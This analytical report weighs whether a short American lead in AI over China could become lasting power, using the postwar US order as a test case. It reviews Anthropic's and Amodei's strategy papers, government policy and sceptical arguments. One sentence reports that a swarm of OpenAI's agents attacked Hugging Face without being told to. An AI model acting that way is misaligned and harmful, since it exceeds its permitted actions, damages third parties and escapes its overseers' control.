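# Can a lead in AI be turned into lasting power? The American order after 1945 as a test case

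## The question and its terms

A common claim in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) and world politics is that the first country to build sufficiently powerful AI will gain an advantage over its rivals that outlasts its head start. The claim usually concerns the United States and China. The head start may last only months, or at most a few years, but proponents expect the advantage to last for decades.

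In this report, a *lead* is the amount of time by which one state's best technology is ahead of its nearest rival's. A *lasting advantage* is the power, influence or favourable rules that outlast the lead that produced them. Analysts usually measure the lead in AI by frontier models, the most capable models at a given date. Many think the most important date is the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that does most cognitive work at least as well as skilled humans.

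The United States after the Second World War is a useful test case because it combined a short lead with a long-lived order. By the dates in Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?*, the American monopoly of the atomic bomb lasted four years and six weeks, from the Trinity test on 16 July 1945 to the first Soviet test on 29 August 1949. Most of the institutions from the same period still operate. In July 1944 delegates of 44 governments met at Bretton Woods, New Hampshire, and agreed to create the International Monetary Fund and the World Bank. Twenty-three countries concluded the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in 1947, and the World Trade Organization took over its rules in 1995. Marshall Plan aid to western Europe began in 1948 and ended a few years later. Twelve states founded the North Atlantic Treaty Organization (NATO) in April 1949, and in 1951 the United States signed security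 treaties with Japan, the Philippines, Australia and New Zealand. These arrangements and their successors make up the post-1945 American order. The United States was its hegemon, meaning a state strong enough to set the main rules of an international order.

Bretton Woods came a year before the first atomic bomb test, so the nuclear monopoly cannot explain it. People who bring up 1945 in AI debates still tend to mean the bomb. Experts and officials regularly compare the possible arrival of superintelligence (AI that surpasses humans in every field of thought) to the early nuclear age, including the years of American monopoly, according to the Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw*. The parallel with the postwar monetary, trade and alliance institutions is less familiar, and much of it is reconstructed from historical work that does not mention AI.

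### Three steps, and three meanings of "lasting"

Advocates seldom spell the claim out. It needs at least three things to happen:

1. The leader stays ahead long enough to act.
2. It turns the lead into power or bargaining strength.
3. It embeds that power in arrangements that last.

How long a lead needs to last depends on what the leader wants to do with it. Nine months is ample time to find weaknesses in a rival's computer networks but far too short to rebuild an army or an industrial base. Conversion, the second step, means turning better models into something other states want or fear, such as faster growth, superior weapons, or a service they would hate to lose. *'Winning' AI Arms Races* challenges enthusiasts to explain this step. If the United States reaches AGI a year or two before China, what does it do before China catches up that makes the victory worth having?

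The third step is the most demanding for other states, because they must keep to the arrangements after the pressure has gone. Two ideas from the study of international institutions are relevant here. Institutional lock-in is the tendency of rules and organisations to persist because members would lose more by leaving or replacing them than by keeping them. Strategic restraint means that a strong state accepts limits on its own power in return for other states' consent to its order.

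The whole claim is true only if every step succeeds, so it is less likely than any single step. As an illustration, someone who gave each of the three steps a 60 per cent chance, assuming the previous one had succeeded, would give the whole claim about 22 per cent. A person can therefore think each step more likely than not and still doubt the conclusion.

"Lasting" is also ambiguous, and people arguing about AI often switch between three meanings. It can mean that the technological lead persists. The Dutch company ASML has for years been the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, but the Netherlands is not a hegemon, and the United States has had a large say in where the machines go. It can also mean that power persists after the lead has gone. By 1900 both the United States and Germany made more steel than Britain, the first industrial country,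 but Britain still ruled the world's largest empire and London was still the centre of world finance. Finally, it can mean that institutions persist after the power behind them has declined. Britain and France still hold the permanent seats and vetoes on the United Nations Security Council that they received in 1945, although both have since lost their empires.

The comparison with 1945 can inform only the last two senses. If AI systems that build better AI systems kept the leader ahead indefinitely, the atomic monopoly would be a poor guide, because that monopoly ended.

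### Decisive advantage and the lesser kind

Some writers skip most of this, on the grounds that if a lead brings enough power, the leader needs nobody's consent and can impose whatever arrangements it likes. The standard term for such a lead comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which defines a *decisive strategic advantage* as a superiority in technology and other respects great enough for its holder to attain "complete world domination".

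Dominating the world takes a large advantage, and how large depends on the period. As the EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out, a technology that would have let its owner dominate the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Domination is also harder than destruction. A state that can devastate its enemies does not dominate them if they can devastate it in return or carry on fighting afterwards.

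Bostrom treats the United States between 1945 and 1949 as a possible example of a country meeting this standard. According to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*, an article that draws on his chapter, the United States could in theory have threatened the Soviet Union with a first strike and carried it out if necessary, or used its nuclear monopoly to bring about a world government with America at its centre. Washington never attempted the strike. It tried a mild version of the second course in the Baruch plan of 1946, which would have put atomic weapons under an international agency, but Moscow refused.

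Readers of the book disagreed about how much power the United States could have gained. In the comments on KatjaGrace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), a reading-group post on the forum LessWrong, one participant argued that a few bombs on Soviet cities, with more to follow quickly, could have given the United States control of the world. Another replied that the Soviet Union had lost a very large part of its territory, army and industry to Germany in 1941 and 1942 and had recovered, so losing a few cities might only have pushed it to overrun the rest of Europe. Neither argument can be tested, but the first leaves out the opponent's capacity to absorb damage.

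Whatever the United States could have done, the advantage it used was of a lesser kind. Mateusz, in an analysis of the race argument for the research group Convergence Analysis, describes two such positions for a winner in AI. It might be strong enough to win a war, but only with sizable losses. Or it might bargain from a privileged position but still have to compromise, because it could not dictate terms. Both descriptions fit the America of the late 1940s fairly well. It had the bomb and the largest economy in the world, but it still had to negotiate with London over money and with Paris over Germany, and it could not get the Red Army out of Poland. An argument that a lead in AI can bring lasting advantage therefore has to explain why other states would agree to anything, but it does not have to show that the leader could dominate the world.

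### How the race idea reached Washington

American alarm about losing an AI race dates from 2017, when China's State Council published a plan to make the country a world leader in AI by 2030. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces the history of the idea from that plan. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restrictions on American innovation would let Chinese firms pull ahead. In 2021 the National Security Commission on AI, led by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, called for much higher federal spending and tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment. In October 2022 the Biden administration restricted China's access to advanced chips.

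At first there was no agreement on what the winner of the AI race would gain. Mateusz notes that a 2020 House Armed Services Committee report already called for the United States to win, but that for years such language could refer to ordinary economic rivalry as easily as to world domination. The winner-takes-all view took hold after ChatGPT was released in November 2022. According to Transformer, three ideas then spread together among officials: AGI was near, it would arrive suddenly, and whoever had it first would gain lasting dominance.

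Two essays brought these ideas to a wider public in 2024. *Machines of Loving Grace*, by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, proposed that a coalition of democracies secure a clear lead in AI. In "The Free World Must Prevail", a chapter of *Situational Awareness*, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage, "perhaps comparable only with nuclear weapons". Late that year the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to reach AGI first.

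The Trump administration kept the idea of an AI race but changed what counted as winning. Its AI Action Plan of 2025 opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance, but several of the administration's senior advisers did not believe that AGI was close. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, defined winning as a world that runs on American chips, software and standards. This is called diffusion, the spread of a technology to other states and through a whole economy. Sacks's version is closer to the trade and monetary policies of the 1940s than to the atomic bomb, because it aims for foreigners to choose American systems and then find them hard to leave.

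How far the companies themselves created the idea is disputed. Axios' *AI's global race in the dark* (2025) also traced the demand to "beat China" largely to the industry, which stands to gain contracts and lighter regulation from it. Transformer goes further and calls the story overstated, because AI+, China's most comprehensive plan for AI, does not mention AGI and concentrates on applying AI across industry. This is good evidence of Beijing's stated priorities in that plan, but weaker evidence of what Beijing would do if it came to believe an American breakthrough was near. The five-year plan that China released in March 2026 does mention exploring paths to general AI.

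### The competition in late 2026

American firms lead in frontier models, though not by much. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper from a company with an obvious stake in the matter, estimates that they lead the best Chinese laboratories by "at least several months". The American lead is much larger in compute, meaning the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models and the processing power those chips supply. Chinese laboratories make up part of the difference through their own talent, gaps in the export controls and, Anthropic alleges, large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities cheaply.

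Relations between the two governments are warmer than talk of a race suggests. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*. They have agreed on a direct channel to warn each other of serious AI incidents and on a regular dialogue about "superintelligence", the Trump administration's preferred word for advanced AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing models before release while continuing to compete, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). After the Shenzhen meeting, he said both leaders wanted humans always to take part in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump,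 Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

The United States and China remain at odds over chips. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department announced a rule to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips in data centres abroad. *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, a republished news report on Head Topics, states that shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil now need a licence unless the company has its headquarters in the United States. Beijing threatened countermeasures. In the same week, Trump suggested that Nvidia, the leading American chip designer, might sell its Blackwell chips to China in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced. Under that approach, a lead is a gap that has to be maintained indefinitely.

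The two presidents also differ over international rules. In Shenzhen Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI. Xi said in July that AI development "should not be a solo performance by a single country". He has offered developing nations help with AI and proposed a shared open-source community, as The Daily Jagran's *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'* (2026) describes. After 1944, by contrast, the leading power proposed new international bodies.

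### Three views

One view is that a lead in AI can be made to last. Anthropic, for instance, thinks democracies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China and use the time to shape the rules and norms for AI. A second view is that the lead fades, because rivals catch up before the leader has gained much from being first. Astral Codex Ten's *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives the example of electricity, which made Thomas Edison rich but did not change the balance of power, and is now in every developed country. The essay applies this lesson only if AI turns out to be a normal transformative technology. A third view is that the pursuit of dominance defeats itself, because a rival that expects to be at the leader's mercy has every reason to race harder, cut corners on safety or strike first. Mateusz makes this argument, drawing partly on *The Manhattan Trap*, a report by Corin Katzke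 and Gideon Futerman.

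## The case that an AI lead can be made to last

People who make this case mostly accept that an American lead in AI will be short if nobody protects it. Their argument is about what a government could do with a lead of a year or two. Dario Amodei has developed the argument furthest, first in a few paragraphs of an essay on the benefits of AI and later as the policy of his company, Anthropic.

In *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024), Amodei proposed an "entente strategy". A coalition of democracies would secure the AI supply chain, build quickly, and block or delay its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. This would give it a clear advantage, "even just a temporary one". It would use the advantage to build military superiority (the stick) and to offer a share of AI's benefits (the carrot) to any country that supported its strategy for promoting democracy. As more countries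 joined, those outside would become more isolated, until even the coalition's worst adversaries would be better off giving up the contest and accepting the bargain.

So the lead attracts the first members, and the coalition's size then has to attract the rest. Amodei called this his current guess. He thought democracies "may be able" to turn superior AI into a durable advantage, but warned that it would take "extraordinarily wise decisions" about when to threaten and when to share.

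Three months later, Amodei gave a different reason for expecting the advantage to last. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just come close to American models at low cost, and many people concluded that American chip controls had failed. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, he replied that DeepSeek had roughly matched American models seven to ten months older, at about the cost expected from the industry's normal progress. He added that cheaper training does not make chips less important. If a new method halves the cost, every company that learns of it can train a better model for the same money, and the company with the most chips still comes out ahead.

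Amodei expected AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything to arrive in 2026 or 2027 and to need millions of chips. Smugglers might hide a billion dollars' worth of chips, he argued, but would struggle to hide ten billion. If the controls held, only the United States and its allies would have such models, at least for a time. Because AI systems can eventually help to build better AI systems, that temporary lead might become durable. This argument relies on the technology itself to keep the leader ahead, whereas the 2024 essay relied mostly on allies. The years after 1945 offer a test of a coalition, but not of a lead that renews itself.

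Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, from June 2024, is more concerned with military power. He compared a lead of one to three years in superintelligence with the American-led coalition's technological advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. He expected AI to compress decades of weapons research into a few years, so even a short lead would put a country's weapons a generation ahead. He also wanted the lead for safety, because a country comfortably ahead could spend some months making its systems controllable. In his plan, once China could see that it would lose, the United States would offer it non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting rules against the spread of dangerous systems.

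Amodei made a similar guess in June 2026, writing in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that a nation three years behind in AI could resemble an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. These comparisons show how large an effect the two men expect, but they aren't evidence for it. The case is much weaker if a three-year lead in AI turns out to give only a three-year lead in weapons.

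### Anthropic's route to 2028

Anthropic published *2028* on 14 May 2026, while Trump was visiting China and Congress was debating chip controls, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now-or-never moment for Washington*. The paper describes one scenario in which democracies are well ahead of China by 2028 and another in which China is about level with them.

The favourable scenario begins with chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that puts the computing power produced by Huawei, China's leading chip designer, at 4 per cent of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. Chhabra (2025) had already told the Senate on Anthropic's behalf that access to advanced chips and the tools to make them was the most significant controllable factor in whether China closes the gap.

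If China is so short of chips, its models should be further behind than they are. Anthropic blames two leaks:

- **Chips.** Chinese companies smuggle them in or rent them abroad. American prosecutors have charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Alibaba and ByteDance reportedly train their flagship models on American chips in south-east Asian data centres.
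- **Models.** Chinese laboratories distil them. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three laboratories of generating more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, as The Decoder recounts.

The rented chips are a problem for Amodei's argument of January 2025 that nobody could hide as many chips as China would need, because a company that rents chips abroad does not have to hide them. When the paper appeared, American law restricted the sale of chips but not their remote use. A bill to change that had passed the House by 369 votes to 22 but had not passed the Senate.

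The lead of 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes for by 2028 depends on closing both leaks. In November 2026 Amodei put the current lead over Chinese models at rarely more than six to 12 months, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), so the plan is to roughly double it. Anthropic does not explain how it arrived at its range, but a rough calculation gives a similar figure. The paper cites an estimate that, with tighter controls, the United States would have about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. Amodei's guess in January 2025 was that better methods and hardware together cut the cost of training a given model about fourfold each year. At that rate the cost falls elevenfold in about 21 months, so a developer with one eleventh of the leader's compute would match the leader's present models by then if it kept up with the improvements.

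The calculation leaves out growth in the number of chips China has, which would shorten the delay. The delay also depends on how fast costs fall. If they fell tenfold each year, the same advantage in chips would delay China by only about 12 months.

Anthropic expects the advantage to compound, because more chips allow more experiments, which lead to better methods, and AI models do a growing share of the research. In the scenario, China does not match the American models of 2028 until 2029 or 2030, and democracies use that time to set the rules and norms for AI. The world economy comes to depend on American AI, and Chinese firms find few customers outside a small group of autocracies.

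The last step feeds back into the first, so the lead and the coalition strengthen each other. A commanding lead makes the United States a more attractive partner, and each new partner enlarges both the market for American AI and the group of countries that shapes its norms. The best scientists continue to move to where the most advanced work is. Washington also gains leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance.

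Anthropic describes this race as a continuing contest with no end point, in four areas: the intelligence of models, their adoption at home, their distribution abroad, and each country's political stability during the economic upheaval. It considers intelligence the most important, but concedes that China could make up for slightly weaker models by putting them to work faster and selling them more cheaply.

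That concession makes the argument more believable, but it also makes the lasting advantage harder to identify. Anthropic does not name a treaty or an organisation that would maintain the new rules, and in its scenario they last because the lead lasts. If Chinese developers caught up in 2031, other countries would have little reason to keep following American norms, apart from the cost of replacing the American systems they depended on.

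### The government's version

The Trump administration relies much more on that cost. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 has three parts: faster innovation, more data centres and electricity, and AI diplomacy and security. Under the third, the United States would sell its chips, models, software and standards to any country willing to join an American AI alliance, while enforcing its export controls more strictly. The plan's central claim is that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards", which American Global Strategies' *AI, American Power, and the Challenge of China* quotes with approval. When Trump rejected calls for a slowdown in September 2026, he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Kumari, 2026, *AI slow down*), but did not explain what the winner would gain.

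American Global Strategies, a consultancy that Trump's former national security adviser Robert O'Brien co-founded, argues that a country ties itself to American or Chinese standards depending on whose AI systems it adopts first. The consultancy thinks the United States has years, not decades, to lay the foundations of a democratic AI order. It also suggests that productivity gains from AI could strengthen the dollar's role in world finance, which is the closest it comes to discussing the monetary side of the postwar order.

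On chips, however, it disagrees with Anthropic almost completely. It calls attempts to slow China "particularly counterproductive", because they encourage foreign firms to find other suppliers, and it expects the eventual winner to have a large presence in the Chinese market. Anthropic answers that Beijing was spending heavily on its own chip industry years before export controls began and has still not caught up. Amodei also objects to treating AI as a trade policy issue, because he expects it to become the main source of military power.

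The two strategies conflict over individual sales. If Nvidia sells an advanced chip to a Chinese company, the consultancy sees a customer who may stay with American technology, while Anthropic sees a rival with more compute. The administration has tried to pursue both strategies, as its mixed signals on chips in November showed.

The Atlantic Council's *US leadership in the age of AI* (2026), the report of a commission that included executives from Nvidia, Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, proposes a compromise. It calls for an "allied AI stack" with common standards and shared institutions, "calibrated" export controls, and American help for partners to develop and govern AI themselves. Such help would be closer than a sales campaign to what Washington did for western Europe in the late 1940s, but it would also leave partners freer to disagree with the United States, because they would have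 their own capacity.

### Where the postwar order comes in

These writers draw historical comparisons from several periods. Amodei compares AI's effect on strategy with that of nuclear weapons, but he calls the best outcome an "eternal 1991", after the year the Soviet Union collapsed. Aschenbrenner looked to the 1940s for ways to build the technology. He wanted a successor to the Manhattan Project and a pact among close allies, similar to the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Britain and the United States pooled their atomic research. The Action Plan invokes the space race.

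American Global Strategies contrasts AI with nuclear weapons in the early nuclear age. It argues that nuclear weapons gave a few states "temporary windows of advantage," whereas AI can be used in every sector of an economy and is therefore a broader foundation for national power. AI does have broader uses, but breadth does not make an advantage last, as electricity shows.

Amodei likens the sharing of AI's benefits to Atoms for Peace, a comparison that is more useful than he makes it. Under this programme, which President Eisenhower announced in December 1953, the United States offered other countries civilian nuclear technology in return for promises not to use it for weapons. The proposal led to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which was set up in 1957 and still inspects nuclear sites. By 1953 the American nuclear monopoly had been over for four years, but the United States could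 still found a lasting institution because it had things that other countries wanted and could not easily get elsewhere.

Neither Amodei nor Anthropic argues from the monetary, trade and alliance arrangements of 1944 to 1951, so the strongest form of that comparison has to be reconstructed, roughly as follows. After the war the United States had money, goods and military protection that other countries needed. Within a few years it helped found organisations that supplied these things under agreed rules. Members still had reasons to stay after the Soviet Union built an atomic bomb and western Europe recovered. If AI follows the same pattern, the leader has to be ahead only while governments are settling the rules, provided membership remains worthwhile afterwards.

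On this account, a lead of one or two years might be long enough. Negotiators in Geneva completed the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade in about seven months in 1947. The North Atlantic Treaty took about a year, from the first secret talks between the United States, Britain and Canada in March 1948 to the signing in April 1949. But the trade talks drew on years of wartime planning, and the Atlantic allies had just fought a war together.

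Amodei's proposals of June 2026 look much like the postwar arrangements, although he does not make the comparison. His coalition would have mutual defence, as NATO does. Its members would coordinate their responses to economic crises, which is part of the International Monetary Fund's work, and would share the gains from AI. They would deny chips to outsiders, much as western governments jointly restricted sales to the Soviet bloc from 1950. Each country would keep full authority over its own affairs, and others could join once they met the coalition's standards. The proposals mostly lack strategic restraint, however. Members, presumably including the United States, would have to reject AI-powered repression, but Amodei does not propose giving the other members a say in how Washington uses its lead.

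### Slowing down while staying ahead

In September 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for the whole industry to slow down. Amodei gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without being told to. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside each company, then limiting the pace of progress among companies in democratic countries, and eventually coordinating with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of ability could greatly reduce the danger.

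Amodei thinks developers can slow down without giving up the American lead. He insisted that a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States and its allies, and he supported tighter chip restrictions and stronger measures against theft and distillation, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. The further ahead the democracies are, the more time they have to be careful. Aschenbrenner had made the same point in 2024. Amodei had written in January 2026 that democracies must move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor reported. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, the commentator Alberto thought the West could follow the plan without losing its dominance, because China was too far behind.

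The lead leaves room for only limited delay, though. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), published in November, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. He also wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model can help to build its successor, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). If each wait shortened the lead by its full length and Chinese developers ignored the rule, four waits of 90 days would use up a 12-month lead. The actual loss would be smaller, since developers can do other work while they wait. Diplomats could use the same months to negotiate, but the lead would shrink as they did so.

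Amodei's new position also weakens part of his old argument. In January 2025 he thought a temporary lead might become durable because AI might be able to build better AI. He now calls doing this with no human involvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do" (quoted by Freedom Bunker). If American companies hold back and Chinese ones do not, the process could favour China. If both hold back, neither gets a lead that renews itself, and the case again depends on allies and institutions. The comparison with 1945 therefore matters more to Amodei's position now than when he first set it out.

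In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he considers the danger of a Chinese lead "more asserted than demonstrated". He also finds a deeper contradiction, and asks why anyone should assume that the United States would still control AI if it became powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy and alliances. Amodei said in November that authoritarian states must not build AI first. That explains why he will not stop, but not how AI would be kept under control. For that, he relies on the evaluators, the waiting periods and the research they make time for.

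### What has to be true

Anthropic's version of the case depends on all of the following premises. The government's version could hold even if the first two were false, as long as foreign customers still chose American systems.

1. Chips remain the main limit on progress in AI, and the United States and its allies can keep most of the advanced ones from Chinese developers.
2. Chinese developers cannot make up the difference through distillation, better methods or chips of their own, so the lead grows to at least a year.
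3. A lead of one or two years gives its holder much greater military or economic strength, or something that other states badly want.
4. China does not cancel the gain by sabotage, by war or by racing harder.
5. The leader can spend part of its lead on safety and still be ahead while governments agree on the rules.
6. Other countries accept American terms, even if Chinese models are cheaper and nearly as good.
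7. The resulting arrangements give their members enough reason to stay after China has caught up.

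## The case that an AI lead fades

Sceptics of a lasting AI lead attack different steps of the argument, so an answer to one of them may not answer the others. Some doubt that the best model gives its owner much advantage over the owner of the second best. Others think rivals will catch up too soon, or that power will depend on things a better model cannot supply. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding goes further and offers a general theory of how new technologies make states powerful, which changes how we interpret American success after 1945.

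### Who needs the best model?

The race for the atomic bomb had a finish line, a test on 16 July 1945 that would either succeed or fail. The AI race has no equivalent test, and Just Security's *Rethinking the Global AI Race* (2025) describes it as a long, society-wide effort to build tools and use them.

Jason Furman, a Harvard economist who used to chair the White House Council of Economic Advisers, also sees no finish line in the AI race. In *Who'll win AI race?* (Sweet 2026), he says the leading laboratories may be like makers of ever faster cars. Racing drivers care about the difference between 400 and 500 miles an hour, but everyone else gets by at 100. If AI is similar, the companies at the frontier are competing for a shrinking group of customers.

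Investors value AI companies as if one of them would take most of the market, as Google did in search and Meta in social networking. Furman thinks this is far from certain. People joined Facebook because their friends were on it, whereas one person can use ChatGPT while a colleague uses Claude, and so far either can switch fairly easily. This is a problem for the Trump administration's strategy, which relies on foreigners finding American systems hard to leave. A company that has built its software and data centres around one supplier would find switching harder than a chatbot user would, but more because of the surrounding system than because of the model.

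The car analogy is imperfect because a faster car still only drives, while a better model may do work that earlier ones could not do at all, such as running a research project for weeks. Demand for the best model could then grow. Furman himself treats this as an open question.

Furman also makes an exception for cybersecurity and military espionage, where the second-best model may not work. This exception is large because Aschenbrenner's military case for a lead rests on fields like these. Furman's argument is therefore much stronger against hopes of economic dominance than against hopes of military superiority.

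In CSIS's *AI and Grand Strategy*, Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue for a foreign policy with fewer military commitments. Under that policy, an AI gap between the United States and a rival matters only if it is large enough to endanger American security. They expect several centres of AI power and do not consider Chinese AI an existential threat, partly because the United States has a nuclear deterrent. Their conclusion holds only as long as AI does not undermine that deterrent.

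### Close followers

Alvin Graylin, who has spent 35 years in the American and Chinese technology industries, thinks models are turning into commodities. He reports in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that the Chinese models released around Lunar New Year 2026 performed within a few per cent of the leading American ones at about a tenth of the price. Some small Chinese models run on an iPhone and roughly match the frontier models of a year earlier. The most popular model among users of Cursor, a coding tool, changed nearly every month in 2025. Graylin argues that when a good is this cheap and plentiful, the advantage goes to whoever uses it best.

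The Cursor figures are weaker evidence than the prices because they show only that no company stayed in front for long, and a lead that passes from one American company to another is still an American lead. The price comparison is between countries, but models that score within a few per cent of each other on a standard test can differ more on hard tasks. Both the size of the gap and how much of the catching up is copying are disputed.

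Graylin's most original point is that the American military cannot use a new model immediately, because certifying it for national security work can take more than 12 months. He cites reports that the military planned recent operations against Iran with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was by then 20 months old. If certification takes a year and America's lead is shorter than that, Chinese laboratories could match a model before American forces are allowed to use it.

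Graylin answers that even if Washington sped up its paperwork, the advantage might still vanish within weeks or months, unless the United States used an untested system in an all-out surprise attack, which he expects would bring devastating retaliation. He thinks advantages in hacking are brief too. He points to tests in which OpenAI's publicly available GPT-5.5 did about as well as Anthropic's Mythos, a model that had attracted attention for its cybersecurity abilities. Both companies are American, so this shows how quickly one company can match another, but it is weaker evidence of how quickly China could.

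Graylin concedes that in a war, export controls could give the United States time to adapt, coordinate with its allies and strengthen its defences. But he does not think they can bring permanent dominance. He considers the present controls unenforceable, and also counterproductive because denying China American chips leads it to develop its own faster.

The writer Dan Wang makes a similar argument about superintelligence in his annual letter for 2025, which the Lowy Institute's *Is the development of AI really a "race"?* quotes at length. Wang expects Chinese laboratories to follow closely if American ones reach it first. Unless the advantage is immediately decisive, he sees no reason to assume the United States could keep a monopoly, since it could not keep one on the atomic bomb.

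Sam Roggeveen, who wrote the institute's article, replies that being first with the bomb did matter in the Second World War, which would have gone differently if Germany, Japan or the Soviet Union had built it first. He thinks being first mattered less in the Cold War, and the record supports him. The Soviet Union got the bomb second and was one of the two superpowers for the next four decades, while Britain got it third, in 1952, and went on losing its empire. On this view, the value of being first depends on whether the rivals are already fighting for survival.

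Graylin and Wang cite the end of the atomic monopoly as evidence that an AI lead would fade. It is good evidence against a permanent technological lead. But Anthropic already expects China to match the American models of 2028 within a year or two, and hopes to settle the rules before then. A sceptic of that plan has to show that the leader would gain too little bargaining power in the meantime, or that its rules would not last.

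### Several contests at once

Bargaining power might be scarce if a lead in models does not bring a lead in anything else. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under President Biden, and Jim Mitre of the research organisation RAND take this view. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count at least five races between the United States and China:

- to build the most capable models;
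- to bring AI into the armed forces and intelligence agencies;
- to bring it into the whole economy;
- to supply the chips, data centres and standards that the rest of the world uses;
- a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid.

They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and a far more precarious position in the rest. American security agencies do not get early access to the latest models, and they buy slowly. China installs more industrial robots than any other country and has "dark factories" that run day and night without workers. American suppliers concentrate on wealthy countries, which leaves room for cheaper Chinese systems elsewhere.

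In *The Myth of the AI Race* (Foreign Affairs, 2026), Kahl expects "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity". American companies would keep the lead in the most advanced AI services, while Chinese companies would spread slightly weaker but cheaper models around the world and do better at putting AI into machines and factories. He thinks Trump's December 2025 decision to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers made this more likely. A divided lead would make it harder to sustain an order with one hegemon, because other countries could get part of what they needed from each side.

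However, the contests overlap more than the list suggests. By Kahl's figures, American companies control about 70 per cent of the world's AI compute and Chinese companies about 10 per cent. He notes that this helps American companies train larger models and serve more customers. The same chips could also run models for an army, a bank or a foreign ministry. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* accepts that the United States would have the decisive advantage if only compute and AGI mattered, but adds that Chinese policymakers care more about efficient models and their use in industry.

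Compute helps least when a country has to turn advances in AI into physical things. In an article for the Council for International Relations–Greece (CFIR), Ariel Levite of the Carnegie Endowment and Athanasios Platias, a Greek professor of strategy, write that digital and physical power "operate on different clocks". AI may help design a better submarine, but someone still has to build the shipyard. Better battery chemistry is of little use without mines, refineries and factories. A country can gain a technological lead quickly and then need decades to turn it into power, which gives its rivals time to respond.

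### Renewal

Levite and Platias argue that even if the American lead in AI became formidable, China would have every incentive to counter it, and no single technology is likely to keep a country ahead through a decades-long rivalry. They borrow a test from the political scientist Samuel Huntington, who wrote in 1988 that a great power must above all be able "to renew its power".

Their example is the Cold War, which neither Sputnik nor the moon landing decided. They attribute the American victory to a political, economic and industrial system that kept producing new advantages after earlier ones had stopped being decisive. For example, after the Soviet atomic test of 1949, the United States tested a hydrogen bomb in 1952 and sent submarines with nuclear missiles to sea in 1960. The Soviet Union matched both, but the United States also led the development of microelectronics.

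If they are right, the American order may have lasted because the United States kept renewing its power with new leads after the one it held in 1945. A country that used an AI lead to found institutions would then need further leads to sustain them.

Levite and Platias fear that Washington is betting too much on AI, while China also invests in batteries, shipbuilding, energy and biotechnology. They admit that China's approach risks waste and political rigidity, and that nobody knows which will prove better. One reply is that if AI speeds up research on batteries, ships and medicines, a bet on AI is partly a bet on all of them, and AI could become a means of renewal. Physical processes would still take time, so the country would also need the capacity to build what its AI designed.

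A capacity for renewal is also easier to recognise in the winner of a contest than to measure beforehand. Ding's theory is more specific about what to look for.

### Ding's theory of diffusion

Ding sets out the theory in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024). He argues against an older explanation, leading-sector theory, which holds that states rise by dominating innovation in the most important new industries. The Foundation for American Innovation's *From Laboratory to Hegemony* quotes the political scientist Daniel Drezner's summary that a great power becomes hegemon "through a near-monopoly on innovation in leading sectors". This theory was influential in the 1980s, when officials in Washington feared that Japan's strength in consumer electronics and semiconductors would make it the leading economic power, as Wellisz (2024) recalls in *Tomorrow's Electricity*.

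Ding argues that the most important technologies are general-purpose ones, such as electricity. A general-purpose technology keeps improving, has uses in most parts of the economy and works in combination with other inventions. He explained in China Leadership Monitor's *CLM Insights Interview with Jeffrey Ding* that nearly every sector might adopt such a technology, so a country that spreads it well benefits in almost all of them.

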